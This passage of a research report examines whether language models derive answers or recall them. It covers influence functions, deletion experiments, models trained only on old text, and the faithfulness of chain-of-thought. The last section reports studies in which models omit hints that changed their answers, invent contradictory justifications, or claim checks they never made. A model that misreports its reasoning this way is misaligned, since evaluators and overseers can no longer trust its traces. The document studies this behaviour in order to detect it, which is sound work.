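Most residual text would be paraphrases rather than exact copies, so Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded biographies, and these models could still supply the personal details. With many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies did better when given only the name than the model trained on identical copies. However, a model trained on paraphrased MMLU questions failed to answer the original questions.

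An invented dye may be a poor guide to xenon, because the model has learned nothing else about the dye. Decades of textbooks call xenon inert, which could make the fact harder to learn, but the model has also learned a lot of chemistry that supports the fact, which could make it easier. Developers could test this by inventing some facts that contradict a general rule and others that fit what the model has already learned. The dose of 0 is especially important for facts that fit. In the *Hubble* biographies, a model could often infer a person's nationality from their birthplace, even with no copies in its training data.

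### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining tests one set of texts at a time. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of each of millions of documents. They approximate what would happen to an answer a if one training document x counted slightly more:

influence of x on a ≈ ∇log p(a) · H⁻¹ ∇log p(x)

Here ∇log p(x) is the change in the parameters that would most quickly make the document more probable, and ∇log p(a) is the corresponding change for the answer. H describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. Multiplying ∇log p(x) by the inverse, H⁻¹, estimates where the parameters would settle if training gave the document extra weight. A positive result means the document makes the answer more likely. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

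In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used this method to compare how models answer factual questions and simple maths problems. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and estimated the influence of 5 million pretraining documents containing 2.5 billion tokens. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for over half of the factual questions with the smaller model and over a third with the larger one. For the maths problems, these documents rarely contained the answer or the intermediate results.

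The maths problems also shared influential documents. A document that helped the model find the slope of one line tended to help it find the slope of another, and many of these documents explained the method or contained code for it. The influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next. The xenon answer could be examined in the same way. If the most influential documents state that xenon reacts, the model probably recalled the fact. If they explain how to compare ionisation energies, and also influence the model's answers about other reactions, it more likely derived the fact.

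However, the 5 million documents were only a small sample of the pretraining data, so a document outside the sample could have stated an answer. Simple arithmetic is also easier to learn as a general method than Bartlett's argument is. The scores only estimate what retraining would show, so their value depends on their accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies found influence functions computationally demanding and fragile when applied to neural networks. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared influence estimates with ordinary keyword search for a model with 8 billion parameters. Keyword search was better at finding documents that stated a fact, but training the model again on documents with high influence scores raised the probability of the fact more. The documents that state a fact are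 therefore not necessarily the ones that most influence whether the model produces it.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) compares estimates with actual retraining and reports that the predictions of existing methods often correlated only weakly with the results for large neural networks. The paper's own method, which calculates how a small change in the data would affect every step of training, predicted the results almost perfectly. But its tests on language models involved only further training of existing models, and no one has shown that it works for the full pretraining of a large model. The method also has to work through the whole training process again for each answer, so it would be useful for a developer who wants to examine one important answer.

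Influence functions also handle duplicates poorly. If the model can learn the xenon fact from any of ten pages, removing one changes little, so each page gets a low score. Adding up the ten scores would greatly underestimate the effect of removing all ten. The estimates are therefore most useful for choosing which documents to examine or to leave out of a real retraining run.

### What has to be removed

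Deleting every statement of a fact may leave plenty of evidence for it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on separate pieces of evidence. In one task, the training text gave only the distances between various known cities and an unnamed city, identified by a number. The models could then name the city as Paris and answer further questions about it without writing out any reasoning first. The ability was unreliable, particularly in the smaller model and when the hidden pattern was complicated.

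Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) later found a limit to this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained models on pairs of invented facts that together implied a third. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew from pretraining. A model already knows many things related to a withheld fact about a real substance, so developers should expect some inferences of this type.

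If the model still gives the answer after developers have deleted every statement of the xenon fact from its training data, it may have used hints such as a catalogue entry for xenon difluoride. To find out, developers can retrain the model several times, deleting more of the data each time.

| Deleted from the training data | What a correct answer would then suggest |
|---|---|
| Statements that xenon reacts with platinum hexafluoride | The model used other evidence, possibly hints |
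| Also every mention of a noble-gas compound | It didn't need to know that such compounds exist |
| Also the salt of oxygen and platinum hexafluoride | It found a different route from Bartlett's |
| Also all other evidence of how strongly platinum hexafluoride takes electrons | The deletion missed something, the prompt helped, or the model guessed |

These conclusions assume that each deletion was complete and that the prompt contained no hints. Suppose the rate of correct answers is 0.80 with all the text, 0.60 after deleting statements of the fact, and 0.10 after also deleting text about other noble-gas compounds. The models trained without the statements then relied mostly on evidence that noble gases can react. That still counts as derivation under the definition used here, but it is a much smaller achievement than Bartlett's. Training only on text written before the discovery removes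 both kinds of evidence, but it also removes everything else written since.

The last row of the table is a problem for Yang's proposal to remove a result together with its forget-closure. Taken literally, the proposal leaves nothing to derive the result from. If a model could still derive it from the remaining premises, those premises would entail it and should have been in the closure too, so a success would only prove that the closure was incomplete.

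Yang avoids this by allowing the model to keep certain axioms and tools, but the definition of the closure doesn't determine which ones. In mathematics, the basic axioms and the rules of inference are a natural choice. One of Yang's suggested tests keeps these but removes a theorem and the lemmas leading to it, and the model has to produce a proof that a program such as Lean can check. The axioms entail the theorem, but the model has to find the steps for itself. Another test removes a well-known method for searching text (the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm) and requires the model to write an efficient search program from general principles.

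Chemistry has no such agreed starting point. Suppose developers delete the oxygen salt but keep a later measurement of E, the energy that platinum hexafluoride releases when it gains an electron. With Bartlett's figures for xenon, the energy change is roughly

ΔH = 1170 − E − 458 = 712 − E

so the reaction should go ahead if E is above 712 kJ/mol. A model that had learned such a value could derive the xenon fact by this route without knowing anything about the oxygen salt. But the measurement is also a building block that leads to the result, so a strict reading of the closure would remove it as well. With both gone, neither a chemist nor a model could make the prediction except by finding some other evidence of how strongly the substance takes electrons.

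Developers should therefore choose the permitted premises before they delete anything, and check that they are sufficient by giving them to a chemist who hasn't seen the answer or to a strong model. Otherwise a failure is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model can't generate the knowledge itself, which Yang treats failure after a thorough removal as evidence for, or equally that the developers removed a premise anyone would need to derive the fact.

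Yang also proposes removing the closure by unlearning, which takes much less compute than retraining. Because unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it, an apparent derivation could still be recall. Yang includes tests for leftover knowledge, but a model trained from scratch without the material gives stronger evidence.

### Cost, variation and model size

A single training run for *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips, or five days on 128 of them. The contract for all its pretraining runs came to $476,000. *Hubble* used about 200,000 hours on the older A100 chip. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation in *Deep Ignorance*, so nearly all the computation in a counterfactual test goes into training the extra models.

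The number of models depends on how much the answer varies between runs. If the chance of the answer has a standard deviation of s between runs, and developers train n models in each group, the standard error of the estimated effect is

s × √(2/n)

Suppose s is 0.15. With one model in each group, the standard error is 0.21, slightly more than the effect of 0.20 in the case of 0.80 against 0.60. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 18 models in each group. At the size used in *Deep Ignorance*, those 36 training runs would need about 560,000 hours of processor time. An effect of 0.75 is much easier to establish, because three models in each group would give a standard error of 0.12. Asking the same model the question more times measures that model more precisely but doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

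Developers can save money by taking two copies of a partly trained model and continuing to train one with the statements and one without. The partly trained model must not have been trained on the statements already. This shortcut puts every statement near the end of training, where the *Hubble* models memorized more, so it would tend to exaggerate the effect of statements that appeared throughout the real model's training.

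The other obvious saving is to use a smaller model, but a small model may be too weak to answer whether or not it was trained on the statements. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. It used standard medical tests only on the largest, because the smaller models did too badly on them, even without filtering, to show any effect of filtering. If a small model gives the xenon answer with probability 0.02 after training on the statements and 0.01 without them, a large model might still recall the fact.

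The effect of deletion can also grow or shrink with model size. A larger model needs fewer copies to memorize a statement, which increases the effect, but it may also be better at working out the answer from what remains, which reduces it. In the translation experiment by Briakou and colleagues, deletion hurt the larger model much less than the smaller one. Developers who can't retrain their full model could train pairs of models, with and without the statements, at several smaller sizes and plot how often each gives the answer. If the rate without the statements is still rising at the largest size they train, the full model may succeed without them.

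## What happened when models trained on old text were asked about later discoveries?

A model trained only on text written before a discovery should never have seen that discovery stated. Several groups have built such models from digitised books and newspapers, and some have tested them on later events, inventions and theories. But later text keeps getting into the training data, and the people and models involved in the testing keep introducing hints.

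Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested the best-known test. He asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein arrived at in 1915 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026).

### The relativity test

According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a current model to ignore everything after a date such as 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. It would, however, be much cheaper than training a model on old text.

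A model can recognise relativity even when every name in the question has been changed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to choose which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. One pair set Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether theory. Across five pairs, three historical and two invented, the model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% with every name changed, which is no better than guessing. It still picked relativity in all 12 attempts with the names changed, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

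By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity (1905), proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent (1907) and used this idea to predict that the sun bends starlight (1911). A model with a 1911 cutoff that stated the equivalence might therefore only be repeating what it had read. A better question would be how much the sun bends starlight. For light that grazes the sun, Einstein's 1911 argument gives a little under 0.9 arcseconds, while his later theory of general relativity gives about 1.75. A model that answered 1.75 and could justify it would have gone beyond the 1911 argument, unless it had drawn on later text or hints in the prompt.

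*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving the model only observations from before relativity and "consistency constraints" that a new theory must satisfy. These premises would be fair, but whoever chooses the constraints already knows which ones mattered to Einstein.

The two best-known date-limited models don't suit Hassabis's relativity test. One has a cutoff of 1930, when general relativity was already famous, and the other has a cutoff of 1900, before special relativity. TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Language Model from 1913*, has a cutoff closer to what the test needs, but it was trained on English text, and Einstein published his early papers in German. Luo and colleagues mention the relativity test as a use that requires a model without leaks, and they found leaks in TypewriterLM.

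### talkie-1930 and President Roosevelt

Levine and colleagues released talkie-1930, a language model with 13 billion parameters, in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. To catch misdated documents, they filtered the training data with a classifier they built to detect short runs of words typical of later writing.

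Some later text got into talkie's training data. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936 and what important laws he had signed, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three laws from his New Deal. Levine and colleagues attribute this knowledge to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in another. They also report that the larger model has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

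Recall is the only plausible explanation for the names of the laws in the model's answer, because nobody in 1930 could have worked them out and the question didn't supply them. Roosevelt's name is weaker evidence of recall, since he had just won re-election as governor of New York by a wide margin and a well-informed reader might have guessed him. The model misdated two of the laws by two years, which is still consistent with recall, because a model that has seen a fact only a few times may well get the details wrong.

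Levine and colleagues found that later information can get into the training text through transcription, as well as through wrong dates and later introductions. The most accurate systems for converting scans of old pages into text are modern AI models, which sometimes insert modern facts. The researchers therefore relied on older software, which makes many more mistakes. In their experiments, models trained on its raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. If talkie fails to derive something, garbled text may be part of the reason.

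Post-training is another source of modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it further on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes the model's behaviour anachronistically; the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles afterwards. The base model, which has had no post-training, would be safer for a test of discovery, though it is harder to question.

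Outsiders can download talkie but can't search its training data for leaks. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) hoped that the developers would publish the data later. The developers planned to release a larger model in the summer of 2026, but none had appeared by early October.

### Writing Python with a vocabulary from 1930

The most interesting success reported for talkie is in programming. Levine and colleagues gave it problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises, along with a few other Python functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. Models trained on old text did far worse than matching models trained on the web, but slowly improved with size. All their correct answers were either simple one-line programs or small changes to an example.

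Levine and colleagues show one correct solution from talkie. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

Recall is very unlikely, since Python dates from 1991, but the prompt contained everything except the change of sign. The copied line has three plus or minus signs, and only changing the first gives a working decoder. A model that copied the line and flipped one sign at random would be right a third of the time, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The published example can't show whether the model did this or reasoned about inverses.

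Counting all the attempts would help. If talkie flips the first sign in far more than a third of the attempts in which it flips a sign, it isn't choosing the sign at random. Researchers could also use a code that no change of sign can undo. For example, if the letters are numbered from 0 to 25 and the encoder multiplies each number by 5 (starting again from 0 after 25), the decoder has to multiply by 21.

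The matching web-trained model is an imperfect control for talkie. The two models have the same architecture and used the same amount of training computation, according to *talkie 13b*, talkie-lm's list of its models. But talkie-lm's documentation warns that their training data differ in more than date, for example in the mix of subjects. If the web-trained model answers a question about relativity and talkie doesn't, the reason could be the missing discoveries, the mix of subjects or the transcription errors. A cleaner comparison would use two models trained on the same old text, with accounts of one later discovery added for only one of them.

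### GPT-1900 and the photoelectric effect

Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) is a more direct attempt to get a model to rediscover modern physics. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text meant to date from before 1900. He gave it prompts that listed experimental observations and assumptions that might be wrong. It gave partly correct answers about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

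The puzzle is that brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, whereas light of a higher frequency does. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets. The greatest energy an electron can leave with is

K = hν − W

where ν is the frequency of the light, h is a constant that Max Planck had introduced, and W is the energy needed to free an electron from the metal.

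Part of Einstein's explanation, the idea that light consists of particles, was available long before 1900. Newton had held this view, and nineteenth-century books discuss his theory at length, usually to reject it. If a model answers that light must consist of particles, it may be recalling Newton. To test whether it has derived Einstein's explanation, it is much better to look for the idea that the energy of a packet of light is proportional to the light's frequency.

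Text that names Einstein also got into GPT-1900's training data, in a translator's foreword. Hla, who publishes his models and data as mhla, describes a filter that could have let this happen. It rejects any document that contains an unmistakably modern term such as "photon" or "transistor", mentions years after 1900 at least five times, or contains three or more ambiguous terms such as "quantum" and "radiation". A short foreword with one or two dates could pass all three rules, unless Einstein's name was on the list of banned terms. The example terms are also better at catching recent documents than early ones. Physicists didn't call packets of light photons until 1926, so a 1910 paper about "light quanta" would have to be caught by one of the other rules.

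Modern models also contributed to GPT-1900's later training. According to Luo and colleagues, its instruction data consists of answers that modern language models wrote freely. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the card for the version on which Hla built his physics models, lists 32,489 of these conversations. Hla then used reinforcement learning, in which a modern model rewarded GPT-1900 for better answers to physics problems. A judge trained on modern physics may give higher marks to answers that resemble it, so this process can push the model towards a conclusion that no old text contains. One resulting model, described in the card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation after 385 steps. Hla chose that step because it had the highest evaluation score, so the figure probably overstates the model's performance somewhat.

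The prompts also reflect hindsight. Suppose a prompt describes the photoelectric effect and lists "light delivers its energy continuously" as an assumption that may be wrong. The model then only has to deny that assumption to produce the central idea of Einstein's explanation. It doesn't have to decide which assumption to doubt, which was most of the work in 1905.

The model cards raise a further problem with the dates. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, by mhla, notes that the standard GPT-1900 base model includes some data from after 1900. The physics models also had extra training on physics texts from before 1905, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, although Hla's post gives the limit as 1900. The difference matters because Planck proposed in late 1900 that hot objects emit energy in fixed amounts, and Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that brighter light doesn't give the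 electrons more energy. A model trained on both findings would start roughly where Einstein did. Testing it would be a reasonable way to see whether a model can reach his conclusion from there, but success would be much less impressive than reaching it from the physics of 1899.

Hla also tested how robust the answers were by adding decoy assumptions to the prompts, and these derailed the model. This suggests that the model had relied heavily on the original lists to identify what to doubt. The decoys may instead have merely distracted it, which Hla could check by adding the same amount of irrelevant text without any new assumptions.

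Hla interprets the results cautiously, and other evidence supports his caution. Luo and colleagues tested the GPT-1900 base model on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. It scored 23.9%, while guessing would give about 25%. This score may understate what the physics models can do, because the questions are in modern English and those models had more training. Still, it would be surprising if a model at this level had derived the photoelectric effect without a lot of help.

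The model may still have recalled the answer, picked it up from the prompt, derived it in a limited way, or been steered to it by rewards from a judge with knowledge of the answer. Hla has already trained a stricter line of models in which both the base model and the physics texts stop before 1900. Testing those models before any instruction data or rewards, with prompts that give the observations but no suspect assumptions, would remove most of the help. If the ability appeared only after reinforcement learning, Hla could repeat that training without any problems about light. A model that still improved on the photoelectric effect would have learned something more general than which answers on that topic the judge rewarded. Hla has published the training data, so others can search it for early papers on light quanta.

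Hla's other models offer rougher comparisons. The training text for *GPT-1905* covers Planck's early work but not special relativity, so comparing it with the strict pre-1900 line could suggest how much Planck's idea helps. However, *GPT-1905* trained on about 40 billion tokens, so the five extra years aren't the only difference. Hla warns that *GPT-1964* is mostly useless because he trained it on too many newspapers. Its training text should include the right answer, so it could otherwise have shown how well a model of this size performs after training on text about the discovery.

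### How much later text gets in

TypewriterLM shows that leaks persist even when developers are very careful. Luo and colleagues trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. For post-training, they required every word of an answer, except common function words, to come from an old source passage. However, a modern model still wrote some of the questions and rated the results.

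TypewriterLM's answers nevertheless included the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, and an earlier version's included the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both answers to long-running publications that the library catalogue had dated by their first year. The Journal of the House of Representatives began in 1789, so the catalogue gave that date to a volume from the second half of the twentieth century. GPT-1900's training data also comes partly from digitised library collections and could have the same problem.

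Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking several models about 1,744 historical events. The table shows how often the chat versions' answers included correct information that was not in the question.

| Model | Cutoff | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

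GPT-1900 may appear to have the least leakage partly because it recalls the least about its own period. A model that recalls few of the events in its training text will also recall few of the leaked ones. To adjust for this, we can divide the last column by the one before it, which gives 1.7% for talkie, 3.0% for TypewriterLM and 1.5% for GPT-1900. Talkie and GPT-1900 are therefore about equal. These ratios are very rough, since GPT-1900's 0.2% represents only two or three events, and some answers may have been lucky guesses.

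The test can also miss leaks that show up under direct questioning. Under a stricter rule that also required the right year, talkie scored 0.0% on later events, even though its developers had found that it knew about the United Nations. Post-training also affects the result. Before post-training, talkie was right about only 8.8% of the earlier events, so an evaluator who tested only the base model for leaks might conclude that it had never seen facts that it merely failed to produce.

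How well a model predicts text on average is an even less sensitive test for leaks. Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions were worse for events after 1930, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, which is good evidence that its training data lacked most later text. But one leaked article about light quanta would not noticeably change the average.

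### Better trials

A model trained only on old text may write fluently about a concept it lacks. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that a model trained on Classical Chinese explained the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. Those answers are obviously wrong, but a generous judge might mistake a phrase in an equally confused answer about light and energy for insight. Evaluators could guard against this by mixing in answers about made-up phenomena, without telling the judge which are which. If the judge finds insight in those too, partial credit for the photoelectric effect is weak evidence that the model had any.

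A series of models with different cutoffs would also help. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, mentions one such series, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Evaluators could ask each model whether atomic nuclei contain a neutral particle. James Chadwick discovered this particle, the neutron, in 1932. If only the models with cutoffs after 1932 mention it, they probably recalled it. If an earlier model does, the evaluators should look for leaked text and for hints such as Ernest Rutherford's 1920 suggestion that such a particle might exist.

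The same approach would be harder to use for Bartlett's xenon compound. Chemists first made platinum hexafluoride in the 1950s, so it isn't in the training text of a model like talkie, and the prompt would have to describe how strongly platinum hexafluoride takes electrons. A model with a cutoff just before Bartlett's experiment wouldn't need that description, but much of the text from the 1950s is still in copyright.

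The main obstacle for now is that date-limited models are weak. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. On the knowledge questions where models had to write their own answers, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Talkie is less likely to have read about a later discovery, but it also has far less of the knowledge and skill needed to derive it. If talkie can't derive something, a stronger model with the same cutoff might still be able to.

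*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests getting round this problem by inventing an artificial world with hidden laws and asking a model to find a simple theory of it. The strongest current models could take this test, because their training text can't state the laws of a world invented after they were trained. The designers would still have to avoid hinting at the laws in the prompt. They would also have to avoid copying the laws too closely from real physics, since a model could then recall a familiar equation and try it.

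## Does the written reasoning show where the answer came from?

Evaluators will often start with the reasoning trace because they can read it without the training data and without training a second model. A model that works through Bartlett's argument before naming xenon may still not have derived the answer from it. Whether a trace is valid, whether it caused the answer and whether it is complete are separate questions.

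Validity means only that the steps in a reasoning trace are sound. Faithfulness covers whether the trace caused the answer and whether it is complete. A trace caused the answer if the model would have answered differently without it. It is complete if every source the model used appears in it, including cues in the prompt and remembered text.

For example, a model might reason soundly from the ionisation energies without mentioning that it considered xenon only because the question named it. The written reasoning would be valid and might well have caused the answer, but it would be incomplete.

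### Planted hints

Researchers usually test whether written reasoning is complete by planting a source for the answer in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, using models that wrote out their reasoning only when prompted to. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes two of their cues: worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, and answers attributed to an authority. These cues systematically changed the models' answers but went unmentioned in their explanations.

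Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and notes the answer, then picks a different option at random and asks again with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that this option is right. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch, so the tester checks whether the trace mentions it. The result is

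disclosure rate = (switches where the model mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six types of hint: an authority's suggestion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual mark, an answer in the question's metadata, an answer in grading code, and an answer presented as improperly obtained. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

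Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, asking each of 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hint types. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs, or about 29%. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. Acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, according to a keyword count, so an evaluator who sees only the final answer will miss many of them.

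Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is the most worrying result for withheld facts, because a prompt that leaks one contains a helpful hint.

How much an evaluator can infer from a trace that mentions no cue depends on how often the model mentions the cues it uses. Suppose half of a model's correct answers came from prompt leakage, and the model mentions the cue in 25% of those cases. Of 200 correct answers, 100 would involve no leak and 75 would be leaked answers with no mention of the cue. Leaked answers would then account for about 43% of the traces that mention no cue. If the model mentioned the cue in 90% of leaked cases, the figure would be about 9%.

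Exact disclosure rates are hard to establish because someone has to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a model may mention a hint only while checking its finished answer. They used a language model to judge traces, but only 36% of the mentions it identified were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

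The test also works less well on models that ignore hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic document reporting that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. If a model rarely uses hints, testers have few cases from which to estimate how often it mentions the ones it uses. The post's title suggests that its author still finds the tests useful.

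### Incomplete or misleading?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a hint doesn't make a trace unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, and a short text can't describe all of it. They therefore distinguish an incomplete trace from one that misrepresents the computation.

Their own hint tests produced similarly bad results. Three models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed their answer. The researchers then sampled 128 responses per question to see whether a model that left out the hint once would mention it on another attempt. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares.

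Part of any such increase is simple arithmetic. If a model mentions a hint with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of mentioning it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 16, this is 81%. Zaman and Srivastava put more weight on the differences between types of hint, which suggest that models can report some influences but not others. That is a good reason not to call every trace that omits a hint deceptive. But an evaluator who wants to explain one past answer has only the trace for that answer, and sampling 15 more won't reveal what the model left out of it.

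They also found that a trace can pass on the influence of a hint it doesn't mention. When a model read the original question without the hint but with such a trace, it often became more likely to choose the hinted option. The trace had therefore helped to cause the answer, rather than only justifying it afterwards. For xenon, a leading question could similarly steer a model towards the right ionisation energies, and the trace might then contain only chemistry.

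### Contradictory reasoning without planted hints

Models can also write misleading traces when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" They removed pairs where the same answer to both could be correct. Each model answered every question ten times.

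In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly compared hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 63% of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" had no real meaning for places on different continents. Each trace looks reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the model chose an argument to fit the answer "no".

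The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points. That leaning also had to favour the wrong answer on the question the model did worse on. By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. The rates are low for the better models, but the test can detect only one kind of unfaithfulness.

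Arcuschin and colleagues considered whether changing the wording had led the models to recall different facts. In the median model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs changed the argument but not the stated facts, so differences in recall can't explain those pairs. In another 52%, only the facts changed, as when a model gave the same film two different release dates. The researchers suspect that the models chose facts to suit an answer, but their evidence is weaker for these pairs.

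Evaluators could run a similar test with xenon by asking "Is xenon easier to ionise than the oxygen molecule?" in one conversation and "Is the oxygen molecule easier to ionise than xenon?" in another, repeating each many times. If the model kept changing the ionisation energies to support a yes to either question, the figures probably didn't produce its answers. Consistent figures would be some evidence that they did, but a model can also recall the same figures each time and use them to justify an answer it already had.

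The researchers also found unexplained jumps in answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed to have examined the problem carefully and concluded that no larger n works. The conclusion is right, but the model had not justified it.

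Such a jump shows that the written steps are insufficient, but not that the model remembered the solution. The researchers found the same behaviour on the 2024 competition, which took place after the models' training cutoffs, and manual review confirmed 14 of the 17 cases that their automatic check had flagged. A model can also guess from a pattern, or work something out without writing it down.

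*Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds cases in which the model gives no false reason but leaves out an important part of its decision. Checking the stated steps would not catch this, because they could all be true.

### Why longer reasoning can be recall

Reasoning often helps models answer questions that seem not to need it. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B and two versions of Gemini 2.5 on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, most of which asked for a single fact. All three models can answer with reasoning on or off.

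With reasoning on, the models were more likely to give the right answer on the first attempt, and the gain was often larger when they had up to 100 attempts. On one set of questions, Qwen's chance of getting the answer at least once nearly doubled. Reasoning didn't help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although there were too few complex questions to compare them firmly. The models apparently knew facts that they couldn't produce without first writing something.

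To find out why, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the model must have benefited from the computation it did on the extra tokens. Beyond a certain length, more filler made the answers worse.

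Elsewhere, the paper gives expected accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9% with ordinary traces. So meaningless text provided most of the benefit of reasoning on a single attempt. But it never fully matched ordinary reasoning when the researchers counted success over many attempts, so the content of the traces also mattered.

The useful part of the reasoning was often a list of related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that directly answered the question, and gave the model the rest with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

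On both sets of questions, such lists recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, meaning that the related facts make the right answer easier to retrieve. They removed only statements that explicitly connected the answer to the question, so the answer's name could remain elsewhere in a list. This might explain some of the improvement, because a model is more likely to repeat a name that appears in its input.

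Factual priming makes the xenon trace hard to interpret. A model might write that platinum hexafluoride oxidises oxygen, compare the two ionisation energies, and conclude that xenon should react. These steps could be the premises of a derivation, or they could help the model remember an account of Bartlett's experiment, as the list of kings did in the earlier example. In both cases the steps are true, and deleting them could change the answer. A model can therefore recall an answer even when its trace is valid and helped produce that answer.

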